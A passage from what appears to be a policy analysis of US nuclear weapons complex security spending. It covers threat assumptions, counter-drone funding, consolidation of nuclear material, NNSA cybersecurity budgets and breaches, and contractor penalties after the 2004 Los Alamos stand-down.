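DOE's defenders pointed to newer intelligence. In March 2008 Glenn Podonsky, who ran DOE's security office, told a House subcommittee that the 2005 version relied on "intelligence data that is rather dated". Lobsenz cited sources who said the 2008 policy came partly from better analysis of the threat to particular sites. But Podonsky had also said that DOE needed to decide whether it was necessary to spend so much to meet the 2005 standard, so intelligence and money may both have played a part.

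The timing supports the critics' claim that DOE reduced the assumed threat to fit its budget. By 2008 the sites were about to miss a deadline, and DOE adopted a lower standard that had no deadline. The intelligence may still have changed, and the documents that could settle the question are secret. The critics' case is strong for 2003 and plausible for 2005 and 2008.

Limiting the assumed threat can be reasonable, because no site can prepare for every possible attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial nuclear sites, limits its design basis threat to attacks that a private guard force could reasonably defeat, and regards larger attacks as the government's responsibility. GAO wanted the commission and DOE to adopt a common standard because both oversaw sites with Category I material. The commission and the NNSA disagreed, and the commission argued that protection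 should depend on how someone might misuse the material at a particular site.

More seriously, lowering the assumed threat can hide a risk. In the invented example, a site scored 0.45 against the larger group of attackers. If DOE went back to planning for the smaller one, the site would score 0.72 with the same guards and fences. If DOE kept the larger group in the plan, an official would have to accept the remaining risk or find the money to reduce it. Some DOE and Pentagon officials made a related objection in 2003, arguing that DOE should not adjust the number of attackers to suit the target.

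In 2003, DOE assumed fewer attackers at sites where terrorists might be able to build a crude nuclear bomb on the spot than at sites with complete weapons, because its experts thought a finished weapon would be more attractive to steal. DOE's own inspectors replied that the worst outcome at both kinds of site was a nuclear explosion. GAO also found the distinction unconvincing, and it is hard to see why a bomb built on the spot should justify a weaker defense.

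### Drones

In 2003 DOE added attacks by aircraft to the design basis threat but relied on other agencies to stop them. Sites only had to limit the damage, for example by changing how they stored nuclear material. Drones are harder to leave to other agencies because an attacker can launch one from just outside the fence, so the NNSA buys its own equipment to counter them.

The NNSA does not publish a separate figure for counter-drone systems at its sites. The money is part of the $251.4 million it wants for physical security systems in 2027, which is $16 million more than in 2026. Spending on drone defenses at the sites therefore can't rise by more than $16 million unless the NNSA cuts its spending on other equipment.

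The Department of Energy plans to spend $109 million between 2027 and 2031 on vehicles that can defend a moving convoy against drones. It wants $10 million in 2027, when it plans to buy hardware and two prototype vehicles, and expects to spend about $38 million in 2029 and $39 million in 2030. In each of those two years, the vehicles would cost about as much as 25 guard posts.

Those amounts cover only equipment. The transport program plans to use its shrinking staff budget to pay and train the people who will operate the equipment.

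## Moving nuclear material together to reduce guarding costs

After DOE raised the number of attackers its sites had to defeat, it could strengthen the defenses at every site or keep its most dangerous material in fewer places. In 2005 GAO recommended that DOE's plan for meeting the new threat include consolidating material. DOE set up a committee on this that year, but never combined its efforts into one plan. Even so, by the end of 2012 the NNSA had removed all Category I and II material from Sandia and Livermore and from one outlying area of Los Alamos.

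### Why emptying a site saves more than trimming its guards

Even a small vault needs a full guard force, so removing half of its plutonium usually does not lower guarding costs if the other half is still enough for a bomb. A site can cut its guard force sharply only when the last Category I material leaves.

Suppose that two sites each keep 30 guard posts for their Category I material, and that each post costs about $1.5 million a year, as calculated earlier. Cutting 10% of the posts at both sites would save $9 million a year but weaken security at both. If one site instead sent all its material to the other, which added five posts for a new vault, the two would save 25 posts, or $37.5 million a year. The example is invented, but it shows why even an expensive move can pay for itself.

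A site without Category I material still needs a lot of security. Livermore and Sandia would each receive about $100 million for security in 2027 because they have weapon designs, classified computers and thousands of staff to protect.

### Technical Area 18 and Sandia

At Technical Area 18, Los Alamos scientists used machines to bring uranium or plutonium together until it sustained a chain reaction. According to POGO, mock attackers in tests there regularly succeeded in stealing material or blowing it up. In 2007 the group described Technical Area 18 as the only site that DOE had emptied so far.

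The NNSA moved four of the machines to Nevada, but restarting the experiments took longer than planned. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Audit Cites Lack of Contractor Integration For Delay in Reestablishing Criticality Capability* describes an inspector general's October 2013 audit of the delay, several years after the material had left.

Nevada also had trouble upgrading its own security. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security at the Nevada National Security Site* (2015) found long delays and cost increases in a project to install Argus, the security system that the NNSA is now replacing. The cost had quadrupled before the NNSA put the project on hold, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Audit cites costly missteps in security project at Nevada nuclear complex*. Budget documents suggest that the system was for the Device Assembly Facility, where the machines from Los Alamos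 now operate. Nevada's old system was wearing out anyway, so the move was not the only cause of these problems.

Emptying Technical Area 18 probably saved less than emptying a whole laboratory would have, because Los Alamos still had to guard the plutonium at Technical Area 55. Security there also needed expensive work, one phase of which was priced at $245 million, according to the title of an inspector general's report, *NNSA's Management of the $245 million Nuclear Materials Safeguards and Security Upgrades* (2014).

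Sandia gave up its nuclear material in 2008, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Special nuclear material removed from Livermore* (2012). It was probably the easiest laboratory to clear, because it mainly designs the non-nuclear parts of weapons. It is unclear how much money this saved.

### Lawrence Livermore

Removing the nuclear material from Livermore was harder because its scientists worked with plutonium and people lived nearby. The first shipment left for Los Alamos in late 2006 (NNSA, 2006). The agency planned to finish in 2014, but a year later it moved the date up to 2012. Staff had to process and package the material for shipment or discard it, according to *Overview of the De-Inventory Effort at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2013).

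DOE had not always worked toward that goal. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008) complained that within three years DOE had doubled the amount of plutonium Livermore could store and pursued new plutonium work there. POGO wanted the material removed before 2012 and estimated that keeping it until then would cost an unnecessary $160 million.

The NNSA announced on September 21, 2012, that it had removed the last Category I and II material from Lawrence Livermore. Its statement, reproduced in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Completes Removal of High Security Special Nuclear Material from LLNL*, estimated the saving at about $40 million a year. That matches POGO's figure if POGO was counting four years of delay, but the two estimates may have come from the same DOE numbers, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

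The inspector general had looked into complaints about the removal, including a claim that Livermore's security costs were excessive. The resulting report, *Inquiry into the De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material*, found no support for the complaints. But the inquiry was about alleged misconduct, so it doesn't confirm that the NNSA later saved $40 million a year.

If the saving has lasted, it now totals about $560 million over 14 years, not adjusted for inflation. Costs at the sites that took the material offset some of that saving. ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore Completes De-Inventorying Effort* (2014) lists five of these sites: Los Alamos, Nevada, Savannah River, Y-12 and Idaho National Laboratory. Savannah River put its last shipment from Livermore in a storage complex called K Area, where the Department of Energy (DOE) later began an Argus project. DOE's *Current Performance on Projects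 with Approved Baselines* (2023) gives the project's cost as $79.4 million and its completion date as March 2028.

That is about two years of Livermore's claimed saving. K Area already held other plutonium and would have needed a modern security system anyway, so the move accounts for only a small part of the $79.4 million.

### The uranium storage building at Y-12

Y-12 consolidated material within its own site by building the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility to replace storage in several older buildings. The facility opened in 2010 and cost about $549 million. Three protesters reached the building's outer wall in 2012.

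Y-12's new storage did not let it shrink its protected area much, because workers were still processing enriched uranium in other buildings, including the 80-year-old Building 9212. The area covered 154 acres in 2008 and about 150 in 2021. The new uranium plant is supposed to take over the processing, but GAO (2025) expected it to reach full operation only in 2034, eight years late. Until then, Y-12 has to guard the old building as well as the new storage.

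### The West End project

The western part of Y-12's protected area contained large, contaminated buildings that the plant no longer needed. DOE wanted to demolish them, but every cleanup worker would have needed a top clearance while the buildings were inside the fence. The West End Protected Area Reduction moved the fence, leaving about 70 acres outside it.

The project took a long time to start. *At Oak Ridge* (Schneider, 2014) reported that the NNSA had planned it as part of the new uranium plant. The agency stopped work in January 2014, probably because it was under pressure to cut the plant's cost, and moved that year's $24 million to other projects. In 2017 the administration requested nothing for the project for the following year. House appropriators proposed $23.4 million anyway and wanted quarterly reports until the NNSA showed it was committed, according to *House, Senate committees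 recommend funding to reduce Y-12's Protected Area* (Huotari, 2017).

Construction began in April 2021. The original figures come from NNSA's *West End Protected Area Reduction project at Y-12 breaks ground* (2021), and the revised ones from GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026).

| Stage | Cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 2021 | $160 million | July 2025 |
| Revised plan, February 2024 | $265 million | April 2028 |
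| Result | About $260 million | June 2026 |

The project finished 11 months late and about $100 million, or 63%, over its original budget. Separate work on utilities delayed access to the site, and officials said a subcontractor defaulted. Poor early planning and unexpected ground conditions also forced design changes. GAO reported that the contractor running Y-12 did not formally tell the NNSA when it first became clear that the project would miss its targets.

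After the NNSA approved the new plan, builders dug up mercury, and a broken water main washed away some of the site preparation. Officials warned that they might have to revise the plan again. But the project finished slightly under the revised budget and 22 months ahead of the revised date, so the 2024 schedule seems to have included a generous margin.

### What the West End project saves

NNSA's *The West End Protected Area Reduction Project is Complete* (2026) projects gross savings of $300 million to $500 million. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major construction concludes on West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12* gives the project's cost as $260 million.

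| Millions of dollars | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Projected saving | 300 | 500 |
| Net saving after the actual cost of 260 | 40 | 240 |
| Net saving if the project had cost 160 | 140 | 340 |

At the low end, the overrun used up more than two-thirds of the net saving. Delay also reduces the value of the savings, because the NNSA has already spent the money and the savings will arrive as the old buildings come down. If they arrived evenly over 20 years and were discounted at 3% a year, they would be worth between $223 million and $372 million today. The project's result would then range from a loss of $37 million to a gain of $112 million. Faster demolition would improve it.

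The $260 million also paid for a new entry building, six new sections of fence and sensors, and repairs to three old ones. Y-12 would have had to replace some of this equipment even if the fence had stayed where it was, so counting the whole cost against the savings makes the project look somewhat worse than it is.

Most of the saving appears to come from cheaper demolition. The NNSA bases its estimate on cleanup workers no longer needing special clearances, and Schneider reported that the agency's spokesman said in 2014 that the main economic benefit would come during demolition. The DOE Office of Environmental Management's *Major Protected Area Project to Reduce Oak Ridge Costs, Accelerate Cleanup* (2021) expected the smaller area to cut cleanup costs there by more than 40%. If cleanup accounts for the entire saving and the cut is exactly 40%, the work would have cost $750 million to $1.25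 billion behind the old fence.

Y-12 also expects lower operating costs, but neither it nor the NNSA has published a figure for security alone. The smaller area would have to save $13 million a year in security, the cost of about nine guard posts, to repay $260 million over 20 years. The Department of Energy does not mention such a saving in its explanation of the 2027 security request.

Large cuts in the guard force seem unlikely, because the guards still have to defeat the same attackers. The fence may also shrink less than the area inside it. If the protected area were a square, cutting it from 150 acres to 80 would shorten the fence by only 27%. The fence would shorten more if a long, narrow site lost one end, and Y-12 is closer to that shape.

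The NNSA paid for the project from its Defense Nuclear Security budget, but much of the benefit will go to DOE's cleanup office, which has a separate budget. This may help explain why the NNSA was slow to build it, since a project can be worthwhile for the government as a whole but a poor use of one agency's security money.

### The risks of keeping material in fewer places

Nuclear material in transit is no longer behind the barriers that would slow down attackers. DOE's convoys have a good record, though, and the risk of a limited number of trips seems reasonable if it leaves one fewer site to attack. The case for consolidation is weaker if scientists at the emptied site still need the material, because then the trips continue or the scientists have to travel.

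Moving the material may also disrupt some work. In *The De-Inventory of Special Nuclear Material at Livermore Lab is Complete*, Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group critical of the laboratory, welcomed the removal but questioned whether Livermore could remain a "full-service" weapons design laboratory. Livermore still designs warheads 14 years later, so the removal did not end its main job. The long interruption to the Technical Area 18 experiments is better evidence that moving material can disrupt work.

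Consolidation also leaves fewer alternative sites, so a fire, strike or safety problem at the only site that can do a certain job could stop that work across the complex. Keeping more material in one vault is less of a concern for theft, because thieves need only enough for one bomb and an ordinary Category I vault may already hold that much.

Construction delays can also use up the savings. GAO found that the NNSA's 16 large projects under construction were $4.8 billion over their original budgets, and two buildings at Y-12's new uranium plant accounted for almost 80% of that. Those buildings are mainly for production and safety, so not all of their overrun is a security cost. But each extra year of construction means paying to guard Building 9212 for another year.

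### Pit production brings material back

The 2006 law that led to the removal of material from Livermore set a goal of removing Category I and II material from all the national security laboratories by March 1, 2012, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General. Los Alamos is one of those laboratories, and it is now expanding its plutonium work.

The NNSA wants to make 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible, split between Los Alamos and Savannah River. GAO describes a plan for Los Alamos to reach 30 a year by December 2028. The laboratory will need to move more plutonium and admit more workers through its buildings. The pit project there includes a $209 million entry control building, due in September 2029.

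Savannah River will take longer. An early estimate was that its main pit building would cost $10.65 billion and be finished between October 2032 and September 2035, but the NNSA is preparing new figures. The site already stores plutonium, so the plant will not add to the number of Category I sites in the country, but it will be another large building to defend, with material that workers handle every day.

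Pit production probably explains little of the large increase in Savannah River's security budget in 2026. The Department of Energy says in its budget request that it has transferred the site from its cleanup office to the NNSA, which suggests that the NNSA was mostly taking over existing security costs.

The extra cost of protecting pit production will depend on how many guard posts the two sites add. At 2027 rates, about 27 new posts would cost $40 million a year, as much as the NNSA said it would save by moving nuclear material out of Livermore.

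Protecting pit production at two sites costs more than protecting it at one, but with two sites an accident at Los Alamos need not stop all production. Using sites that already hold plutonium limits the extra expense. Sending the work to Livermore or Sandia would have meant rebuilding defenses that the NNSA had spent years trying to do without.

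## Cybersecurity spending and breaches

Livermore still has to protect the warhead designs on its computers, even though its plutonium has been removed. The NNSA protects such designs by keeping its classified networks off the internet and paying people to monitor all its networks, both classified and unclassified. The agency is seeking $449.6 million for cybersecurity in 2027, 26% more than in 2026. Since 2005, hackers have broken into DOE's unclassified systems several times and stolen personal data on more than 100,000 people, but none of the best-known intrusions is known to have reached a classified system.

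### How the networks are separated

Staff at the weapons sites use several networks that are supposed to be kept separate. The unclassified network connects to the internet and handles email, payroll, purchasing and open research. One of the two Secret networks described earlier carries national security information, and the other carries Restricted Data.

The Enterprise Secure Network, which carries Restricted Data, is installed separately at each site, using the same hardware and software. The Department of Energy lets staff at different sites collaborate on it through virtual desktops, which display files that stay on a server. A few other classified networks serve emergency teams and especially sensitive programs.

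The systems that hold weapon designs are air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to the internet, so a hacker abroad cannot simply log in. An attacker has to get a person, a device or a piece of software inside and then find a way to get the data out. The systems are still linked to the plants that make the parts, because a laboratory has to send them its drawings.

*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that air-gapped systems are not immune to attack and that much of the research and support work around them happens on less restricted systems. A spy who could read only the unclassified network might still learn who works on a warhead, which suppliers the site uses and when a project is running late.

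### How data gets across

Some data has to move between classified and unclassified networks. Classified systems need software updates and outside research, and classified projects produce some results that staff can release. Organizations commonly use one-way links to address the risk of malicious code in incoming data, and have reviewers or filtering software check outgoing data for secrets. DOE's transport program, for example, is expanding a controlled link that passes information from unclassified systems to classified ones so that its control center can follow convoys.

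Separating classified systems from open ones does little to stop people who already have access. Wen Ho Lee moved weapons codes from the classified system to an open one at his own desk. Portable devices can also bypass the separation. Lobsenz reported in *DoE IG Reveals Laptop Lapses At Y-12 Plant* that people had repeatedly taken unauthorized laptops into Y-12's restricted area. The inspector general found no sign that classified information was lost, but the plant's operator had not reported the problem promptly. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges in about 2010, probably got into an isolated plant on a USB drive.

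Isolated networks also run software and hardware from outside suppliers. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported in *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) that three locations lacked a fully working process to keep counterfeit components out of their systems. That review covered unclassified systems, but classified computers also come from commercial suppliers.

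Maintaining isolated systems has its own risks. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the director of national intelligence linked the November 2026 failure of a classified communications network at the National Security Agency to work on fixing flaws in PHP, a common programming language for websites. Operators of a closed network can delay such fixes longer than operators of a public website, but they still have to make them.

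The NNSA is gradually adopting "zero trust," an approach that assumes an attacker may already be inside the network. Systems check the user's identity and device for each request instead of trusting everyone behind the firewall. This should limit what a thief can do with a stolen password. It is less useful against an employee who needs classified files for work and copies them.

### What the NNSA's cyber budget buys

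The NNSA divides its cybersecurity money between the sites and enterprise operations, which serve the whole complex. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at the sites | 149.5 | 150.3 | 203.3 |
| Enterprise operations | 181.5 | 206.3 | 246.3 |
| Total cybersecurity | 331.1 | 356.6 | 449.6 |
| Information technology | 267.3 | 331.4 | 485.4 |
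| Both | 598.4 | 688.0 | 935.0 |

Most of the sites' cybersecurity money pays for staff, as does most of their physical protection money. The staff share of cybersecurity money is about 86%, which would be $175 million in 2027. If each person cost $250,000 a year, a hypothetical but plausible figure, that would pay for about 700 people. The other 14%, or $28 million, would pay for the sites' security systems.

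Funding for enterprise operations pays for a center that monitors classified and unclassified networks around the clock and responds to attacks. It also covers shared tools, training and mock attacks on the NNSA's systems.

Growth in the cybersecurity budget would slow sharply after 2027. The NNSA projects a budget of $507 million in 2031, which would buy almost exactly what $449.6 million buys in 2027 if prices rose by 3% a year.

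Some of the information technology money also pays for security. Part of the 2027 increase would pay to modernize high-risk classified systems with known vulnerabilities. The transport program plans to use its own money to hire cybersecurity contractors.

In DOE's budget by site, which combines the two lines, Livermore would receive $94.9 million in 2027 and Los Alamos $57.1 million, although Los Alamos has more than twice Livermore's total budget. A laboratory may also pay for computing from overhead, so the difference doesn't show that Los Alamos is worse protected. Outside customers would contribute another $25 million across the complex, about two-thirds of it at Sandia.

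None of these figures covers all of DOE's cybersecurity spending. The department's science laboratories and cleanup sites also have to defend their networks, and its chief information officer provides shared services. A separate DOE cybersecurity office mainly helps protect power grids and pipelines, so adding its budget would overstate what DOE spends on protecting itself.

DOE may find it hard to produce an accurate total for its cybersecurity spending. For the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG examined how the department manages its computing. According to ExecutiveGov, KPMG's 11 recommendations included completing inventories of systems, and DOE accepted them all. Without a complete list of its systems, the department can only estimate what it costs to protect them.

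### Five breaches of unclassified systems

| Breach | Way in | What the attackers got | Classified systems reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA service center in Albuquerque, 2005 | Intrusion into an unclassified computer | Names and Social Security numbers of about 1,500 people, mostly contractor staff | No known access |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory, April 2011 | Fake emails from the personnel department, with a link that exploited a browser flaw | Less than a gigabyte of data | No, according to the laboratory |
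| DOE personnel database, July 2013 | Known flaws in outdated web software | Personal data on about 104,000 people, including some bank details | No known access |
| SolarWinds, discovered December 2020 | A tampered update to network management software | Access to business networks; losses unclear | No, according to DOE |
| SharePoint, July 2025 | Newly discovered flaws in Microsoft's document-sharing software | Access to what DOE called a very small number of systems | No known access |

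The 2005 response was arguably worse than the theft itself. Linton Brooks, the NNSA's administrator, learned of the theft that September, but the energy secretary and the people listed in the stolen file did not hear about it until June 2006. Brooks told Congress that each side of the divided counterintelligence organization had assumed the other had passed on the news.

About 530 Oak Ridge employees received a fake email, and 57 clicked on the link in it. The laboratory cut off its internet access for several days to stop more data from leaving.

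That year's audit of DOE's unclassified systems cited attacks at four sites, and the NNSA objected to how it described the problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Department of Energy lax in protecting information security systems, say auditors*, the agency worried that a "casual reader" would lack the technical knowledge to judge its work. The recent attacks had shown that some of the faults mattered, though auditors do sometimes count trivial faults alongside dangerous ones.

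DOE has published much more about the cost of the 2013 breach than about the cost of the other four. Its inspector general estimated the 2013 cost at $3.7 million, or about $36 per victim. This consisted of $1.6 million for credit monitoring and other help for the victims, and $2.1 million for the time that employees took off to protect their accounts. In March 2013, DOE had paid $4,200 for an upgrade to the outdated software, but it hadn't installed the upgrade by the time of the breach.

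These costs do not include the harm that stolen personnel records can cause. A foreign intelligence service could use the records to work out who has access to weapons secrets and which of those people have money problems.

The SolarWinds attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, put malicious code into a software update that thousands of organizations, including DOE, installed. Prompt updating had been the remedy for the 2013 breach, but in this case installing the update let the attackers in. DOE disconnected the affected software and said the malware had reached only business networks.

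Microsoft blamed the first SharePoint attacks on groups based in China. The flaws affected copies of SharePoint that customers ran on their own servers, and DOE said its heavy use of Microsoft's cloud had limited the damage. Press reports later named the Kansas City plant as one of the affected sites. A spy could learn a lot about the plant's suppliers and production from its unclassified files.

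The lack of any known break-in to a classified system is good evidence that separation works against ordinary hacking. It is weaker evidence about the most skilled attackers, because outsiders depend on DOE's account, and DOE would probably classify the discovery of a spy on a Secret network.

### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, DOE's enforcement office told PanTeXas Deterrence, the company that runs Pantex, that it intended to investigate the improper protection of a classified desktop computer (Department of Energy, *Notice of Intent to Investigate, PanTeXas Deterrence, LLC*, 2026). The notice does not allege hacking or any loss of information.

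Other national security agencies had break-ins that November. Hackers got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, 2026). Days later, hackers breached the Air Force's cloud computing system (SecurityWeek, *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System*, 2026). According to initial accounts, neither breach affected classified systems, which is much what DOE had said about its own breach.

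### What the auditors found

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked whether the NNSA followed six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring them continuously. GAO looked at three kinds of technology:

- Ordinary information technology, which includes the computers used to design weapons. The NNSA fully followed four of the six practices and its contractors three.
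- Operational technology, meaning the software in factory machines and building controls. The NNSA fully followed none.
- Technology inside weapons or in contact with them. The NNSA had carried out or started most of the practices but had no strategy for the particular cyber risks to weapons.

The result for operational technology is the most worrying, because someone who altered a machine tool's software could spoil warhead parts without stealing any secrets. One reason for the result was that the NNSA had not worked out what resources it would need. In June 2023 it was still trying to list the equipment at risk, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023). The weapons themselves are in less danger for now because today's warheads contain little technology that is open to such attacks, but those entering service after 2030 may contain more, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons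 Cybersecurity*.

GAO also found gaps in the supervision of subcontractors, which hold sensitive information about the sites they supply. NNSA rules required the seven site contractors to check their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three did not believe their contracts required it.

The NNSA agreed with all nine of GAO's recommendations. By May 2023 it had not fully carried out any of them, but GAO now lists all nine as closed, based largely on new directives, plans and guidance. On operational technology, for example, GAO had asked the NNSA to identify the resources it needed, and the agency did so in a business case in February 2024. That step was necessary, but it doesn't show that the factory machines are now secure.

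DOE's inspector general tests actual computers, though only unclassified ones. The number of problems has not fallen steadily:

- A May 2023 report listed 35 new recommendations and 38 older ones still open, according to FCW's *Energy Department's cybersecurity program features critical weaknesses, report says* (2023).
- In fiscal year 2024 DOE closed 19 of 63 older recommendations. The inspector general issued 79 new ones, and 120 were unresolved at the end of the year.
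- In fiscal year 2025 the inspector general issued 33 findings, 13 of them repeats from earlier years, and made 73 recommendations, as the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) records.

These counts cover all of DOE, and the public versions don't name the sites, so outsiders can't tell how many of the problems belong to the NNSA. The counts also depend on how much the auditors test. At one location they found more than 510 vulnerabilities from missing updates on 15 servers in 2023 and 660 on 18 servers in 2024. The total rose by nearly 30%, but the number per server tested rose by only about 8%. Of the 18 servers tested in 2024, 17 had such flaws, a year after the auditors had reported the problem.

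The auditors' 2024 findings also included weaknesses that an attacker could have used. At one location, 58 of 62 workstations ran software that its makers no longer supported. Another site had nine printers or similar devices that anyone on the network could connect to without a password. None of the six sites that the auditors examined most closely had effective controls against the removal of data, the most important protection for secrets.

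Some of these sites blamed their cybersecurity weaknesses on a lack of money, and one said it could not afford to meet every requirement. At other sites, the cause was confusion about who was in charge. At one, two organizations each thought the other was responsible for fixing vulnerable workstations, so neither installed the updates. At another, 13 of 25 users with special privileges had skipped their required training, and the cybersecurity team had no authority to disable their accounts, although giving it that authority would have cost almost nothing.

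In May 2025, GAO counted nine open recommendations for DOE's chief information officer, two of them high priority (Brooks, *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations*).

### Whether spending followed the breaches

The budgets are only weak evidence that breaches lead to more funding. The NNSA's combined budget line for information technology and cybersecurity rose from about $300 million in 2020 to $366 million in 2021, but the agency had requested the increase in February 2020, ten months before anyone discovered the SolarWinds intrusion. In the 2022 budget, the first that the administration prepared after the discovery, the line grew by about $40 million, a smaller increase than the year before.

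The SharePoint attack is somewhat more consistent with the idea that spending rises after a breach. It came after the administration had sent Congress its 2026 request, and cybersecurity funding for the sites rose only 0.5% that year. The first request prepared after the attack would raise it by 35%.

DOE attributes the cybersecurity increase to growing sites, more staff, better tools, new threats and federal standards, and does not mention SharePoint. The rest of the weapons budget is also growing, and the NNSA wants a larger percentage increase for information technology than for cybersecurity. The SharePoint attack may have helped the case for more money, but much of the increase would probably have come anyway.

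A larger budget would not have prevented every breach. DOE had already paid for the software that could have stopped the 2013 theft. The SolarWinds breach is a better argument for spending more, because detecting a tampered update from a trusted supplier takes skilled people and good monitoring.

### The classified cloud

On June 30, 2026, the NNSA announced that it had set up a cloud for Secret Restricted Data with Amazon Web Services. It was the first cloud authorized to handle such data across the nuclear weapons complex, according to NNSA (2026). Laboratories and plants can use it to run simulations, analyze data and work on warhead designs with the same tools. It will also host the NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a presidential program to speed up scientific research with AI.

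The cloud is a classified environment separate from the public internet, but using it changes how the weapons complex shares and protects data. Until now, each site has run its own part of the Enterprise Secure Network. In a shared environment, engineers at a laboratory and a plant can work on one copy of a drawing, which should reduce file transfers and the number of old versions left on the network. One team can also install updates for everyone, which would be an improvement at sites where it is unclear who is responsible for them.

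The main disadvantage of a shared cloud is that one mistake can expose more. Baker and Hamilton's warning about keeping many secrets on one small drive applies equally to a cloud that serves eight sites. An administrator with too much access to the cloud could do more damage than one at a single laboratory. The NNSA says the cloud maintains boundaries between its users, and much of the cloud's security will depend on how well those boundaries work.

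The NNSA also has to trust Amazon. The company has far more experience of running large computer systems than any weapons site, and DOE's experience with SharePoint suggests a well-run cloud can be safer than local servers. But the NNSA still has to check its supplier's work. In 2024 the inspector general found that three DOE sites had not done the monitoring needed to spot security changes or threats in their outside providers' systems.

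## Los Alamos shutdowns and financial penalties on contractors

Some of the computer weaknesses that auditors found at DOE sites would have cost almost nothing to fix. A larger budget does little to prevent such failures, so DOE also penalizes its site contractors for poor security. It can cut their fees, fine them or give the contract to someone else.

Los Alamos has been the main test of financial penalties on contractors. In July 2004 the laboratory stopped most of its work because two classified disks seemed to be missing, but the disks had never existed. It took ten months to restart everything. The shutdown probably cost between $121 million and $370 million, and the University of California, which ran the laboratory, received $5.8 million less than its maximum fee. In 2006 police found classified documents from Los Alamos in a private home.

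### How the fee works

DOE reimburses a contractor for the allowable costs of running a site, such as salaries, and pays a fee on top. At Los Alamos in 2004, the fee had a fixed part of $3.5 million and a performance part of up to $5.2 million, according to NNSA (2005). The maximum fee of $8.7 million was less than 0.6% of what the laboratory cost to run. Each year NNSA rated the laboratory's operations, including safety and security, separately from its scientific and national security work.

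When the NNSA put the Los Alamos contract out to bid, it increased the amount the contractor could lose for poor performance. GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that bidders could propose a maximum annual fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million, with 30% fixed and 70% dependent on performance. That put at least $37 million at risk every year, seven times as much as before. The government pays for this leverage because it owes the whole fee to a contractor that performs well.

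The new Los Alamos contract would run for seven years, and the contractor could earn up to 13 more through good work. It needed a performance score of at least 85% to qualify for each extra year, compared with 90% for Sandia's contractor. GAO wanted the 90% standard used everywhere. DOE generally agreed but noted that the Los Alamos contractor would also have to pass a second test to earn an extra year.

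### Fines for mishandling secrets

The 1999 law that created the NNSA also required DOE to include fee reductions for security violations in its contracts, and allowed fines of up to $100,000 per violation. DOE's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* (2005) brought the fines into force more than five years later. Everyone who commented on the draft represented a contractor. Some feared a fine for a single wrongly classified document, so DOE added three severity levels.

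The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties for Classified Information Security* now set the maximum penalty at $187,668 per violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately. For certain nonprofit contractors named in the law, total penalties in a year cannot exceed their fee for that year. DOE cannot fine individual employees under these rules, but anyone who knowingly gives away Restricted Data may face criminal charges.

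DOE's enforcement office investigates, but the NNSA administrator decides whether to issue a notice of violation at the weapons sites. The contractor has 30 days to reply and can later contest a fine before an administrative law judge or in court. A contractor that found, reported and promptly fixed the problem itself may pay nothing. DOE may also waive the fine if it has already cut the contractor's fee for the same violation, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025).

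### The shutdown of 2004

Los Alamos repeatedly lost track of classified disks, including two hard drives in 2000. In December 2003, it halted some computer operations because ten disks were missing, the Los Angeles Times reported in *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. Another item went missing in May 2004.

On July 7, 2004, staff reported that two more disks were missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On July 16 the director, Peter Nanos, ordered a stand-down, which suspended all work except activities that managers considered critical.

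Managers and NNSA officials sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest first.

| Risk | Number of activities | Examples | When they restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | By August 18, 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | Late August to mid-December 2004 |
| High | 18 | Work with nuclear material or classified disks | Mostly October 2004 to February 2005 |

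A few dangerous activities that had continued under special supervision did not return to normal until May 2005. The reviews found almost 3,500 safety and security concerns, and staff had to address 430 of them before the affected work could restart.

By mid-August 2004 there were reports that the missing disks had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). In September, while still searching, the laboratory forced out five employees over the disks and unsafe practices. In January 2005 the NNSA confirmed that several investigations had concluded the disks never existed. Someone had entered bar codes in the inventory for two disks that were never made, and employees had later falsified records to hide the mistake.

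The shutdown had some justification even though no disk had been lost. The laboratory's inventory listed disks that did not exist, so it could not be trusted to show when a real one was missing. The laboratory also had a safety problem, with 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year before the shutdown, up from 81 in fiscal year 2002.

A security check alone could have been much cheaper. On July 23 DOE told all its other sites to stop using classified removable media until they had counted what they held. Almost all resumed within six weeks, at a reported cost of $13.2 million. Few of those sites had problems as serious as Los Alamos did, but the difference in cost suggests that most of the expense there came from stopping work that had little to do with the disks.

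### Why the cost is uncertain

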